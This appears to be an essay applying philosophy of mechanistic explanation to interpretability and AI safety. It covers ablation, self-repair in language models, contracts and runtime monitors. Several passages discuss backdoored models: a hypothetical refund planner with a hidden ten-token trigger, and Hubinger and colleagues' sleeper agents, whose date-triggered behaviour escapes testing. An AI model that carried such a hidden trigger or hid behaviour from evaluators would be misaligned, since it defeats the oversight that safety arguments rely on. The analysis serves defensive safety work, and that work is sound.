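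Some philosophers think the repair lost what was distinctive about the relation between parts and wholes, which it was meant to preserve. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) argues that the four conditions only establish causal mediation, meaning that a cause produces its effect through something in between. Baumgartner and Casini make the same objection. It matters a good deal to a theory of explanation, but much less to someone who wants to know how removing a part would change what a model does, because that question is causal anyway.

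### Why irrelevance is harder to show

Baumgartner and Casini's other complaint is more serious for safety. We may conclude that a part matters if it meets all four conditions, but we can conclude nothing if it fails one. Baumgartner and Casini read Craver as originally wanting to tell good explanations from bad ones by whether they include all and only the relevant components, and a criterion that never excludes anything can't do this. Craver and colleagues accept that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and reply that Craver never offered mutual manipulability as a necessary condition.

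Whoever is right about the book, safety arguments often need the missing half, which is evidence that the other parts don't matter. Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants to rely on an alarm that watches only the part of its planner that approves payments. The shop needs to know that this part can approve a payment, which a few good experiments could show. It also needs to know that nothing else in the planner can approve one, because otherwise a payment may go out without triggering the alarm.

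One well-conducted experiment can show that a part is relevant, because relevance requires only that some intervention on the part makes a difference. Irrelevance requires that no intervention does, and Baumgartner and Gebharter observe that one can support such a negative claim only by induction from failed attempts or by an argument from theory. Theory sometimes helps with networks. For example, we know without an experiment that a component in the ninth layer of a transformer can't affect what the third layer computes in the same pass. But all the components share the residual stream, so the architecture rules out very few other effects.

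Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that does define irrelevance, which they call No De-Coupling. It turns the failure of ideal interventions into the definition. If nobody can ever change the whole without changing some member of a set of its parts, that unbreakable connection is what constitution consists in. A part is a constituent of a phenomenon if, and only if, it belongs to some set that meets four conditions:

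- **Parthood.** What the members of the set do is a part, in space and time, of the phenomenon.
- **Coupling.** Every cause of the phenomenon among the variables under study is also a cause of at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality.** No member can be left out without breaking the coupling.
- **No de-coupling.** The coupling persists however many further variables one adds to the study.

Şerban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, argue that this describes research on memory better than mutual manipulability does.

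The second condition suggests a way to test a claim that researchers have listed every part of a network that matters to refusals. A sceptic can look for a change of prompt that alters the refusal while every listed part stays exactly the same. One such change would prove that the list is incomplete. If the sceptic finds none, the list may still be incomplete. Baumgartner and Casini concede that their theory has this limit in general, since its last condition covers variables that nobody has thought of yet. No finite series of experiments would therefore establish that a part is irrelevant by their definition.

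### Two kidneys

Craver and colleagues use the kidneys to show how a relevant part can fail the inhibition test. Either kidney alone can keep the concentration of the blood within bounds, so the concentration stays normal if a surgeon removes only the left one or only the right one. A careless investigator might conclude from these two results that neither kidney matters and that the patient can do without both.

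No De-Coupling correctly counts each kidney as a constituent, since each belongs to some minimal set, though possibly not the same one. In practice, however, investigators find redundancy by removing parts together, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three, and about 770 trillion sets of ten.

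Large sets do seem to matter. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of attention heads whose removal makes a model's language show signs of a chosen impairment. The search added heads to a group until a measure of the impairment passed a threshold, then dropped any that weren't needed. Of the 54 groups it produced, 50 contained at least two heads and 47 contained more than eight. These groups may not be the smallest possible, but restoring one head was seldom enough to undo the damage. The damaged models answered a median of 4 out of 15 test items correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. Restoring the most helpful single head raised the median to 5.5, while restoring all of them raised it to 8.

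Researchers can test whether a behaviour needs anything outside a proposed circuit by ablating everything else at once, which is quicker than testing each part separately. If two parts outside the circuit can each do the other's job, as kidneys can, this removes both and reveals a dependence that ablating either one alone would miss. If the behaviour survives, the circuit can produce it alone on the inputs tested, though other circuits may be able to as well. The ablated parts may still affect the behaviour when they are present.

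The kidneys are also an easy case because both work all the time. Measuring their activity while the patient drank a litre of water would show both responding, giving a reason not to dismiss either. Language models appear to contain some spare parts that do nothing until the main part fails, and measuring activity before then would not show that they matter.

### Self-repair in language models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model correctly prefers "Mary". The researchers traced this to a circuit that ends in three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When they removed all three, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only about 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before, which the researchers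 called "backup name movers", had begun to copy the name.

A year later, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported something similar on a larger scale. They removed one attention layer at a time from a seven-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts, and compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the total effect of removing it. Later layers often changed what they did, which made up for part of the missing contribution. Training with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, favors networks with backup parts, but this model showed the effect even though its developers had not used dropout.

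They also give a toy model that makes the problem for ablation very clear. An input u sets a part x to the same value, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u),

where f is a later component. There are two simple rules for f under which removing x has no effect on y. Under "erasure", f = −x, so the later component cancels whatever x contributes. Under "self-repair", f is 0 as long as x equals u, and f equals u otherwise, so that the later component steps in if something has tampered with x. The table gives the output for an input of 5.

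| | Intact (x = 5) | Ablated (x = 0) | Steered (x = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 5 | 5 | 13 |

Ablating x makes no difference to the output under either erasure or self-repair, even though x normally produces the output under self-repair and nothing about x ever reaches it under erasure. Steering x distinguishes the two cases. This is a good reason to take Craver's irrelevance clause literally. A part is irrelevant only if we *cannot* change the whole by inhibiting or stimulating that part, so a single ablation is far from enough to show irrelevance.

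Later work found that real models don't follow either rule cleanly. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the research to individual attention heads in a range of models, and found that the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. It is also unclear why models repair themselves.

Researchers had found all the known compensators by removing part of a model and listing whatever changed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that many of these components were already pushing against the removed part before the ablation. Removing that part also ends their opposition to it, which looks like repair. The study tests this idea on four instruction-tuned models from different families and on the circuit in GPT-2 Small.

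Some invented numbers show how alike the two can look. Suppose that a head adds 10 points to the score of the right answer.

| | Later component, before | Total, before | Later component, after the head is gone | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of opposition | −4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine backup | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

In both rows, the total falls by 6 points although the head's direct contribution was 10, because the later component's contribution rises by 4. In the first row, nothing has taken over the head's job and the model is left with no preference for the right answer, so it would be a mistake to infer from these changes alone that the model repaired 40% of the damage in both cases. Before the ablation, the opponent is active and the backup is idle. Recording the intact model would therefore reveal an opponent, and a researcher could measure its strength by weakening the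 head gradually. A true backup might show no activity until the head is completely removed.

Both effects seem to be present in at least one small model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, in which researchers removed ten "retrieval" heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. As they removed more, the combined response of the backup heads grew. A group of copy-suppression heads, which normally hold back the copying of earlier words, did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads again became less active, as expected, because they no longer received the signal they normally counteract. The backup heads hardly reacted, so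 the loss of direct input from the retrieval heads can't be what normally activates them.

For a safety argument, release of opposition is mostly a measurement problem that better experiments can correct. Backups are a worse problem because, after an engineer removes the part that carries out a dangerous behaviour, another part may start to do it, even if the engineer had confirmed beforehand that no other part was doing the same job.

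### A part that waits for its trigger

A part that responds only to a rare input is even harder to find than a backup, which at least becomes active when someone removes the main part. Suppose the shop's planner contains a part that approves any refund whose stated reason includes one particular sequence of ten tokens, and outputs zero otherwise. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences.

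The shop's investigators run a million ordinary messages through the planner. They ablate the part, and no decision changes. They record its activations, which are zero every time. As far as they can tell, changing the part doesn't change the whole, and changing the whole doesn't change the part. These are Craver's two conditions for irrelevance. The part doesn't actually meet them, because they require that nobody can produce such a change, and someone who knew the sequence could show at once that the part matters. The investigators know only what they have tried. Removing parts in groups wouldn't help them, because the part does nothing on these messages, whichever other parts are removed with it.

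They could still stimulate the part by forcing it on. The planner may then approve a payment that it should refuse, which would be a valuable warning. Under the matching condition, they would have to disregard this result, because the part is always zero in their sample and any other value is out of range. Matching guards against calling a part relevant when it isn't, but somebody who fears missing a hidden part should sometimes break the condition deliberately. Doing so produces many false alarms, since many harmless parts will also disrupt a network if forced far enough. It can also miss a part that needs a second signal before it has any effect.

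If the million clean messages are a random sample of the messages the shop will receive, we can be 95% confident that the part changes fewer than about three decisions per million. That still allows for up to about 3,000 bad decisions in a billion messages. This limit doesn't apply to messages from a fraudster who has learned the sequence, or after a change in the messages like the one that triggered Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents.

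If ablating the part changed no decision in a million messages, the shop can also delete it permanently with little effect on its ordinary business. The investigators couldn't prove that the part never does anything, but they can confirm that it's gone by looking at the weights. They would still have to repeat their tests on the altered planner, in case another part has taken over its work, and those tests would again include only the messages they thought to try.

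## Does an unopened part make an explanation worse?

After experiments show that a part matters to some behaviour, investigators still have to decide whether to find out how it works inside. Some philosophers treat an explanation with a black box in it as unfinished, while others argue that leaving out the contents of the box can improve it. The dispute developed over explanations of cells and minds, but it also matters for neural networks, because nobody is likely to open every part of a large one.

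### Sketches, schemas and recipes

Lindley Darden, who wrote one of the new mechanists' founding papers with Peter Machamer and Carl Craver in 2000, distinguishes mechanism schemas from mechanism sketches, both of which leave out details. A schema is an abstract description that somebody can fill in. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "DNA → RNA → protein", a biologist can replace each word with a particular sequence and each arrow with the steps between one molecule and the next. A sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet. Black boxes and question marks stand in for the missing parts, as do words such as "activate" and "inhibitor", which indicate that one thing affects another but not how.

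A part that researchers have closed for convenience can look the same on paper as one they have never opened. In a diagram of the shop's refund pipeline, the writer and the planner would both be labeled boxes, but the researchers could explain the inner workings of only the writer. Anyone who relies on the diagram needs to know which kind of part each box represents.

In a 1975 paper, Robert Cummins described another kind of explanation that omits structure, called functional analysis. A functional analysis explains a complicated ability by dividing it into simpler ones and showing how they combine. For example, a recipe explains how a cook can bake a cake, but it doesn't mention the cook's muscles or brain. Cummins took this to be an explanation in its own right. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver disagree. According to Piccinini's summary of their argument, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism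 Sketches*, such analyses are "elliptical" mechanistic explanations. They describe the mechanisms that neuroscientists study, with some of the structure missing.

Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, replies that a psychological explanation can still explain even when nobody knows anything about the underlying neurons. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver claim to say what functional analyses are, but argue from what functional analyses should be. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the disagreement may depend on what a task is. If tasks don't depend on the mechanisms that perform them, an analysis into tasks is a separate kind of explanation.

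Whoever is right about psychology, the missing structure matters once somebody intervenes. Suppose one person multiplies 12 by 15 by adding fifteen twelves, and another multiplies 12 by 10 and adds half the result. Both methods give 180, so either analysis will predict the answers of someone who calculates correctly. But if both people forgot how to halve a number, only the second person's method would fail, and we can't predict that without knowing which steps each person takes. A functional analysis of a network has the same weakness until somebody localises the subtasks. It may predict ordinary outputs well, but it gives us no reason to expect that deleting certain weights will remove one subtask and spare the others.

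### What a pattern of connections can explain

Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, take a more favourable view of missing detail. They argue that scientists can often explain how a pattern of connections behaves by ignoring what the connected things are. Their example comes from research on network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks.

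One such motif is the coherent feed-forward loop. Gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z needs both X and the product of Y. Suppose the level of Y's product covers half the remaining distance to its maximum every 20 minutes, and Z needs it to reach half the maximum. If X stays on, Z starts after 20 minutes, but if X is on for only 10 minutes, Z never starts. Z stops as soon as X goes off. The loop therefore responds only to lasting signals, whichever molecules serve as X, Y and Z. A full description of the molecules would make this harder to see.

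The arrows alone are not enough, though. If Z needs either X or Y instead of both, the same wiring makes Z start at once and continue for a while after X stops. We therefore have to know the rule by which Z combines its inputs, but not how the molecules carry it out. More specific questions require more detail. For example, we have to measure Y and Z to tell whether the loop ignores a 30-minute signal, because the delay is 40 minutes instead of 20 if Z needs three quarters of Y's maximum.

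Levy also dislikes the word "sketch". In a passage that Kohar quotes in *mechanistic explanatory texts*, Levy complains that mechanists have no category for a model that is sketchy on purpose. They therefore treat the missing structural detail in Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the action potential as a flaw, when leaving it out may have been part of the model's success.

### Relevant to what?

Hardly anyone defends the view that more detail always makes an explanation better. Craver denies holding it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. Boone and Piccinini (2016) argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation would leave things out.

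Craver and David Kaplan proposed in 2020 that only relevant details count toward an explanation's completeness. They call an explanation "Salmon-complete", after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, if it includes everything relevant to the phenomenon and nothing else. Kohar reports that they define the phenomenon as a contrast, so the question is always why P happened rather than P′.

Which boxes we need to open depends on the contrast we want to explain. Suppose the shop refuses a refund for a lamp that the customer bought forty days ago. If we ask why it refused instead of paying, the way the planner handles dates is relevant and the writer is not. If we ask why the refusal was polite instead of curt, the writer is relevant and the planner's handling of dates is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example about a balloon. "Someone heated it" explains why the balloon expanded,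 without mentioning molecules. It doesn't explain why heating makes balloons expand, which depends on what happens inside them.

This resolves much of the philosophical dispute, but it doesn't tell an investigator when to stop. A Salmon-complete explanation of the shop's refusals would have to include how the planner handles dates, yet someone who has tried all 10,000 possible records can predict every refusal without knowing that. Relevance also depends on the mechanism, so investigators who haven't opened a part don't know which of its contents are relevant. If the planner contains a hidden trigger, an explanation that omits it will seem complete to them. Craver and Kaplan don't claim that incomplete explanations are useless, and according to the encyclopedia, how complete an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. People who make safety arguments therefore have to set their own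 standard.

### Quarter-neurons

So far we have assumed that somebody has divided the system into the right parts. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have never managed to say what makes parts the right ones. When a neurotransmitter reaches one end of a neuron, the neuron releases neurotransmitters at the other. Textbooks explain this with membranes, channels and ions. Franklin-Hall offers a rival explanation that divides the neuron into four chunks along its length. The neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitters. This explanation describes real causes and contains nothing false, but it seems to explain almost nothing.

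An explanation that divides neurons into quarters seems wrong, but the reason is hard to state. Craver requires that a component be detectable in several independent ways, that we can manipulate it to change other things, that it exist under normal conditions, and that its properties be stable. Franklin-Hall argues that if the textbook's parts satisfy some version of these requirements, quarter-neurons satisfy it too. Quarter-neurons also pass the test of mutual manipulability. Defining good parts as those that scientists accept would describe what scientists do without explaining it.

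Mechanists usually recommend describing a system in terms of its immediate components, one level down, but this advice is empty until they say what a component is. Franklin-Hall also asks why they stop there. If a black box is a poor explanation because it hides its parts, then opening those parts should improve the explanation too, since each is a smaller black box. Mechanists therefore need a reason not to continue down to the atoms.

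Suppose we cut a forty-layer transformer into four arbitrary blocks of ten layers. Ablating any block changes the model's refusals, and a request for malware changes the activations in every block. All four blocks therefore pass both tests for being part of the refusal mechanism, but we have learned almost nothing about refusals.

The best reply draws on Woodward's idea that explanations cite what makes a difference. On this view, a part needs to be opened only as far as its details make a difference to the outcome in question. Franklin-Hall considers this the mechanists' most promising answer but rejects it. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that Woodward's account puts too few limits on which variables an explanation may use, so it either fails to favor higher-level explanations or favors ones so abstract that they are nearly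 empty.

This may well defeat the reply as a general theory of explanation. It matters less when we are judging a safety claim, because the claim already specifies what we need to predict or change. The four blocks don't help an engineer who wants to remove a model's ability to write malware, since deleting any of them would wreck the whole model. But if the model runs on four computers, and the engineer wants to know what an eavesdropper could learn from the cables between them, the four blocks are the right parts. Sometimes even a nearly empty explanation is acceptable. If a claim covers only inputs that somebody has already run, and the model always responds to them in the same way, we can treat the entire network as one closed box. The reply doesn't work when nobody can say what behaviour they are worried about, because they then have no question to guide their choice of parts.

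### What philosophers ask of explanations of networks

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that answering questions one at a time is not enough for safety. They criticise a "divide-and-conquer" strategy in which researchers develop a separate method of explanation for each context. One such method, LIME, estimates which features of an input mattered most to a single classification. Another identifies what a person would have had to change to get a different decision. They argue that we cannot predict how a system will behave in a new setting from any number of these local explanations, and that we have to understand its functional organisation as a whole to do so.

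Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing could not have predicted this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that responded to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A system that scans for weapons at an airport could have the same weakness.

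The example shows that looking inside a network can reveal failures that routine tests miss. It doesn't show that this requires understanding the whole network, because the explanation depends on one type of neuron and leaves most of CLIP unopened. Kästner and Crook may agree. By "holistic" they mean a focus on how a system's organisation produces its behaviour. This requires knowing how the parts fit together, which many explanations of networks don't show, but it doesn't require knowing how every part works internally.

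One way to test an account of how a system's parts are organised is to rebuild the system from that account. Rabiza calls this recomposition. His example is work by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI on the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They traced how simple edge detectors in the early layers combine into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to match this account and showed both networks the same artificial images. The handmade curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones.

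A working handmade network is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, since a serious gap in the account would probably have caused a fault in the network. But the account covers only ten neurons in the fifth layer, and what feeds into them, in a model with 22 layers and more than five million parameters. Researchers also can't rebuild a part they haven't opened. They can only copy it unchanged into the new network and check that they have described its surroundings correctly. Rabiza adds that even a full account of a network's computation would be a mechanism sketch, because it would leave out the hardware. Rabiza considers this omission harmless unless the hardware affects performance, as it may when a large model runs on a smartphone.

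Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct set of parts. Many use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researcher chooses how many features to allow. Trenton Bricken and colleagues, for example, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Allowing more features often splits one into several narrower ones, which many researchers take as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's real features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues question the assumption that there is a "One True Decomposition". They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and would expect different purposes to need different decompositions.

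That works for explanations that differ only in how finely they divide a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with a more awkward case, in which two teams gave apparently valid explanations of the same model and the mechanisms contradicted each other. To choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compile a list of explanatory virtues. They consider three the most important: simplicity, success on data that nobody had when they made the explanation, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the score

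hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity.

The score penalises the worst kind of black box, where an explanation names a part without describing what it does. For example, "the planner decided" fits any refund decision and predicts none, so its accuracy is low. An explanation that leaves the planner unopened but lists all its responses makes definite predictions.

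But the score can also favour an explanation that is dangerously wrong. Suppose our data on a model like Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents contain no prompts that give the year as 2024. "It writes secure code" and "it writes secure code unless the year is 2024" then fit the data equally well. The second is more complex, so it scores lower, even though it is true. We could correct the error only if somebody thought to collect new data using the right year. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do allow new data to include observations that people seek out to refute an explanation. For safety, a determined search for such observations is worth more than a high score on the data we already have.

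### When a box may stay closed

A safety argument can leave a part unopened for a given claim if nothing inside that part could make the claim false under the stated conditions.

"Could" has to cover everything the investigators can't rule out. If it covered only what is actually inside the part, they would have to open the part to find out whether they needed to. Instead, they should write down what they know about the part, such as its connections, its responses to the inputs they have tried, or a limit on its output, and then ask whether the claim would be true for every mechanism that fits those facts. If so, they can leave the part closed. Otherwise, they have to open it, learn more about it from outside, or make a weaker claim.

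The table applies the rule to the shop's planner, which we assume always makes the same decision for the same record unless somebody changes its weights.

| Claim | Conditions | What the shop knows about the planner | May it stay closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds £500 | Every payment passes through a £500 cap that the planner can't alter | Only that it has no other way to make a payment | Yes |
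| Rudeness doesn't change a decision if the record stays the same | The weights stay fixed | The record is its only input | Yes |
| The planner refuses every refund after thirty days | There are 10,000 possible records and the weights stay fixed | Its response to every record | Yes |
| The planner refuses every refund after thirty days | There are a trillion possible records and the weights stay fixed | Its response to a million of them | No |
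| The planner refuses every refund after thirty days | The shop retrains the planner | Its response to every record before retraining | No |

For the cap, the rule requires less than Salmon-completeness does. The planner affects how much the shop pays out, but the shop can leave it closed because no decision the planner makes could break the limit. With a trillion possible records, the rule is stricter. Even if the planner contains no hidden trigger, the shop can't rule one out, so it can't claim that the planner refuses every late refund. If the million records were a random sample of ordinary business and the planner handled all of them correctly, the shop could still claim that mistakes are rare, as long as business stays the same.

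Every "yes" in the table also depends on facts about the planner's surroundings. The cap has to work, no payment can bypass it, and the record has to be the planner's only source of information about the customer. These facts are easy to check in a pipeline that engineers built from separate pieces, but much harder to establish for part of a transformer, because all the components share the residual stream.

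## Do known parts and known connections give a known whole?

The shop could leave its planner unopened only because of how the planner connects to everything else. This suggests studying the connections first, but two writers on AI alignment disagree about how much that would achieve. Thane Ruthenis expects the connections inside a network to reveal much of what the network is doing. John Wentworth argues that we can understand every part of a system, and how the parts join, without understanding the system as a whole.

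### Reading the messages between modules

Ruthenis imagines a customer who can supply any material and an artist who can make any sculpture. To trade, the customer has to send a message specifying a sculpture, and the artist has to reply with a message specifying the materials. If there were only a few sculptures, the two could number them, as long as "7" meant the same sculpture every time. Numbering a huge range of sculptures is impractical, so the message would probably list features, such as the number of figures and the expression on each face. Anyone who worked out these conventions could read every order, including orders for sculptures nobody had requested before.

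Ruthenis thinks that specialised modules in a trained network are in the same position. Each needs results from the others, so training should settle on a consistent format for passing them. Studying the format would then be efficient, because one discovery would make a whole class of messages readable. Similarly, someone with a pile of programs in an unknown programming language does better to work out the language first than to puzzle over the programs one at a time. Ruthenis also expects that editing a message at an interface would change little beyond what the receiving module does, whereas changing weights inside a module often has unintended effects.

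All this assumes that the network has modules with boundaries between them, but large working software doesn't always have such modules. A programmer who spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, the part of the MySQL database that stores and fetches data, describes a function with more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables. Almost every query runs it. It got this way over two decades of optimisation, mostly because programmers reused whatever variable was at hand, and training may well reuse neurons in the same way.

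The example is weaker than it looks, because MySQL still separates the code that interprets a query from the code that fetches the rows. It shows that a module can be internally messy, which is compatible with Ruthenis's argument. But it also shows that a system can work well for years without clean divisions at the level we examine.

### Understanding every transistor

Wentworth roughly understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write machine code and a compiler for that processor, and how to write a program that trains a neural network. Each step connects to the next, but Wentworth still doesn't understand what the trained network is doing. The same holds for safety, since confirming that every logic gate in a computer behaves properly wouldn't stop the computer from running a malicious program.

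Anyone who knows the program and the weights can calculate the network's output for any particular input, so we needn't suppose that the network contains anything beyond its parts. But they still lack a general answer that covers the inputs they haven't calculated, and this can be hard to get even for simple systems. Suppose 100 switches control a lamp through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, and we want to know whether any setting of the switches turns the lamp on. We know every gate and every wire, but there are about 10³⁰ settings. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability and have proved that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The claim that no message can make the shop refund a late purchase has the same form as the claim that no setting turns the lamp on.

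Wentworth argues against a plan to hire, say, ten thousand researchers and have each interpret one small circuit in a network. Smaller pieces are easier to understand, but they leave more of the difficulty in putting them together. That seems right, though the transistor example is extreme. What we know about transistors is equally true of every program, while a description of a network's circuit is at least specific to that network. The argument shows that understanding the parts need not add up to understanding the whole, but it doesn't establish how often it does.

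Engineers can design large systems so that understanding the parts and connections helps people understand the whole. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code and a chip factory has an enormous number of components, yet people understand both well enough to run and repair them, because the builders chose pieces that would combine in understandable ways. Arguably, though, nobody understands the kernel well enough to guarantee much about it. Engineers also arrived at today's laptops through decades of small steps, and understood each step before they took the next. Training produces a network without that step-by-step understanding, as if engineers had been handed a finished laptop with no earlier models to learn from.

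Somebody could also build a network one understood module at a time, but it would probably perform a good deal worse than one trained all at once. A less drastic option is to train a network whose architecture is easier to take apart. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes one called χ-net, which keeps the layers of a deep network but builds them from tensor networks, mathematical structures in which the output varies in proportion to each input separately. The aim is to let researchers analyse the weights directly. Builders have to choose the architecture before training, so this doesn't help with a network that already exists.

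### What a contract adds

When engineers need a guarantee about a whole system, they usually write a contract for each part rather than rely on a general understanding of the parts. Each contract states assumptions about the part's surroundings and what the part will do if they are true. The engineers then check that the contracts fit together.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the usual definition. A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee, and a component M satisfies it if

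⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

which means that everything M can do either meets the guarantee or happens when the assumption is false. The example there happens to be a language model that issues refunds. The model may assume that another service gives it valid information about what it has authority to pay, and it guarantees that it stays within the authorised limit.

Contracts combine by the assume-guarantee rule. If we write ⟨E⟩ A ⟨G₁⟩ for "part A guarantees G₁ whenever E is true", the rule for two parts in a row is:

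if ⟨E⟩ A ⟨G₁⟩ and ⟨G₁⟩ B ⟨G₂⟩, then ⟨E⟩ A, B ⟨G₂⟩.

The proof is that E implies G₁, and G₁ implies G₂. Systems with feedback need a longer proof, because each part's assumption may depend on the other part's guarantee. The shop's pipeline has no feedback, and the shop could use the contracts in the table to show that it never promises a late refund.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | E: the message gives the true date of purchase in digits | G₁: the record has the true date of purchase |
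| Planner | G₁ | G₂: the decision is to pay only if the purchase was in the last thirty days |
| Writer | G₂ | G₃: the reply promises money only if the purchase was in the last thirty days |

Applying the rule once joins the reader to the planner, and applying it again adds the writer. This shows that if the message gives the true date, the reply won't promise money for a late purchase. The argument uses no facts about how the planner works.

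The contracts have to fit exactly. Suppose the reader sometimes gets the date wrong by up to two days. An item the customer bought 32 days ago can appear in the record as 30 days old, and a planner that correctly applies a 30-day limit to the record will approve the refund. Each part does its job as its designer understood it, but the whole breaks the shop's policy. Somebody who studied the reader and the planner separately could easily miss this mismatch. The shop can repair the argument by setting the planner's limit at 28 days, or by claiming only that it never refunds anything older than 32 days.

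Under the rule, the shop must also show that the planner satisfies its contract. If there are too many possible records to test, the shop can add a simple check after the planner that changes "pay" to "refuse" whenever the date in the record is more than thirty days ago. The planner and the check together satisfy the contract, whatever the planner does.

### Contracts around neural networks

Much of the published work on contracts for neural networks concerns vehicles in which a network interprets camera images and ordinary software steers. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed using assume-guarantee reasoning for such systems and identified the main difficulty as finding assumptions that are both useful and true.

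Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, found a way to calculate the assumption. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far the aeroplane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The aeroplane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it. They modelled the controller and the aeroplane's movements without the camera or the network, and let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong. They then worked backwards from every unsafe state to find which estimates could lead there.

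This left the *weakest* assumption, meaning that a network will keep the aeroplane safe in this model if and only if it meets the assumption. Some false estimates are harmless. Suppose the aeroplane is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, but the network's estimate puts it left of the line and pointing right. The controller goes straight on in both situations, so the mistake makes no difference.

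The assumption was also small. In the coarsest version, with three bands of position and three of direction, the model of the controller and aeroplane had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 bands of position, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, which a laptop generated in 82 seconds. So the contract for a part can be far simpler than the system around it, and presumably simpler than the part.

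Păsăreanu and colleagues did not show that TaxiNet meets the assumption, and they consider a formal check infeasible for a network and camera of this complexity. They propose a monitor that checks the network's estimates as they arrive and aborts if the sequence breaks the assumption. The aeroplane has no other source for its true position, so the monitor uses a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. They checked the model and confirmed that the system with the monitor never breaks either safety rule. But the probability that the monitor aborts rises towards 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with the more accurate of the two networks they tried. Aborting is usually safe on a taxiway but much less safe in the air.

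Another approach is to make the system depend less on the opaque part. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines contracts with proofs, tests and outside guarantees. The paper applies it to a simplified automatic braking system that measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a camera that relies on machine learning. The perception system uses the median of the three readings. If the true distance is 20 metres, the radar reads 19.5 and the laser reads 20.3, then the median lies between 19.5 and 20.3 even if the camera reports 0 or 500. The contract for the perception system therefore needs no guarantee about the camera as long as the other two sensors are accurate.

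The makers of the radar and the laser guarantee the sensors' accuracy only in certain conditions, which covered 35% of the simulated scenes. Vin and colleagues proved that the perception contract holds in those scenes and did all their testing on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car would keep its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system as a black box for the same time gave 91.55%, which their method had beaten within 15 minutes. In a similar experiment with a drone in wind, their method raised the figure from 99.61% to 99.81%.

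The improvement comes entirely from knowing how the parts fit together, which supports the view that connections are worth studying. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because the simulated camera in the braking study returned the true distance plus a small random error and so could not fail in the strange ways that trained networks do. Vin and colleagues also leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

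Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested a real vision system on a quadcopter. They used data to learn a contract, which takes the system's estimate and returns a set of values likely to contain the true one. A controller that allowed for the whole set landed the quadcopter safely, while one that ignored the contract did not.

### Where contracts fail for trained parts

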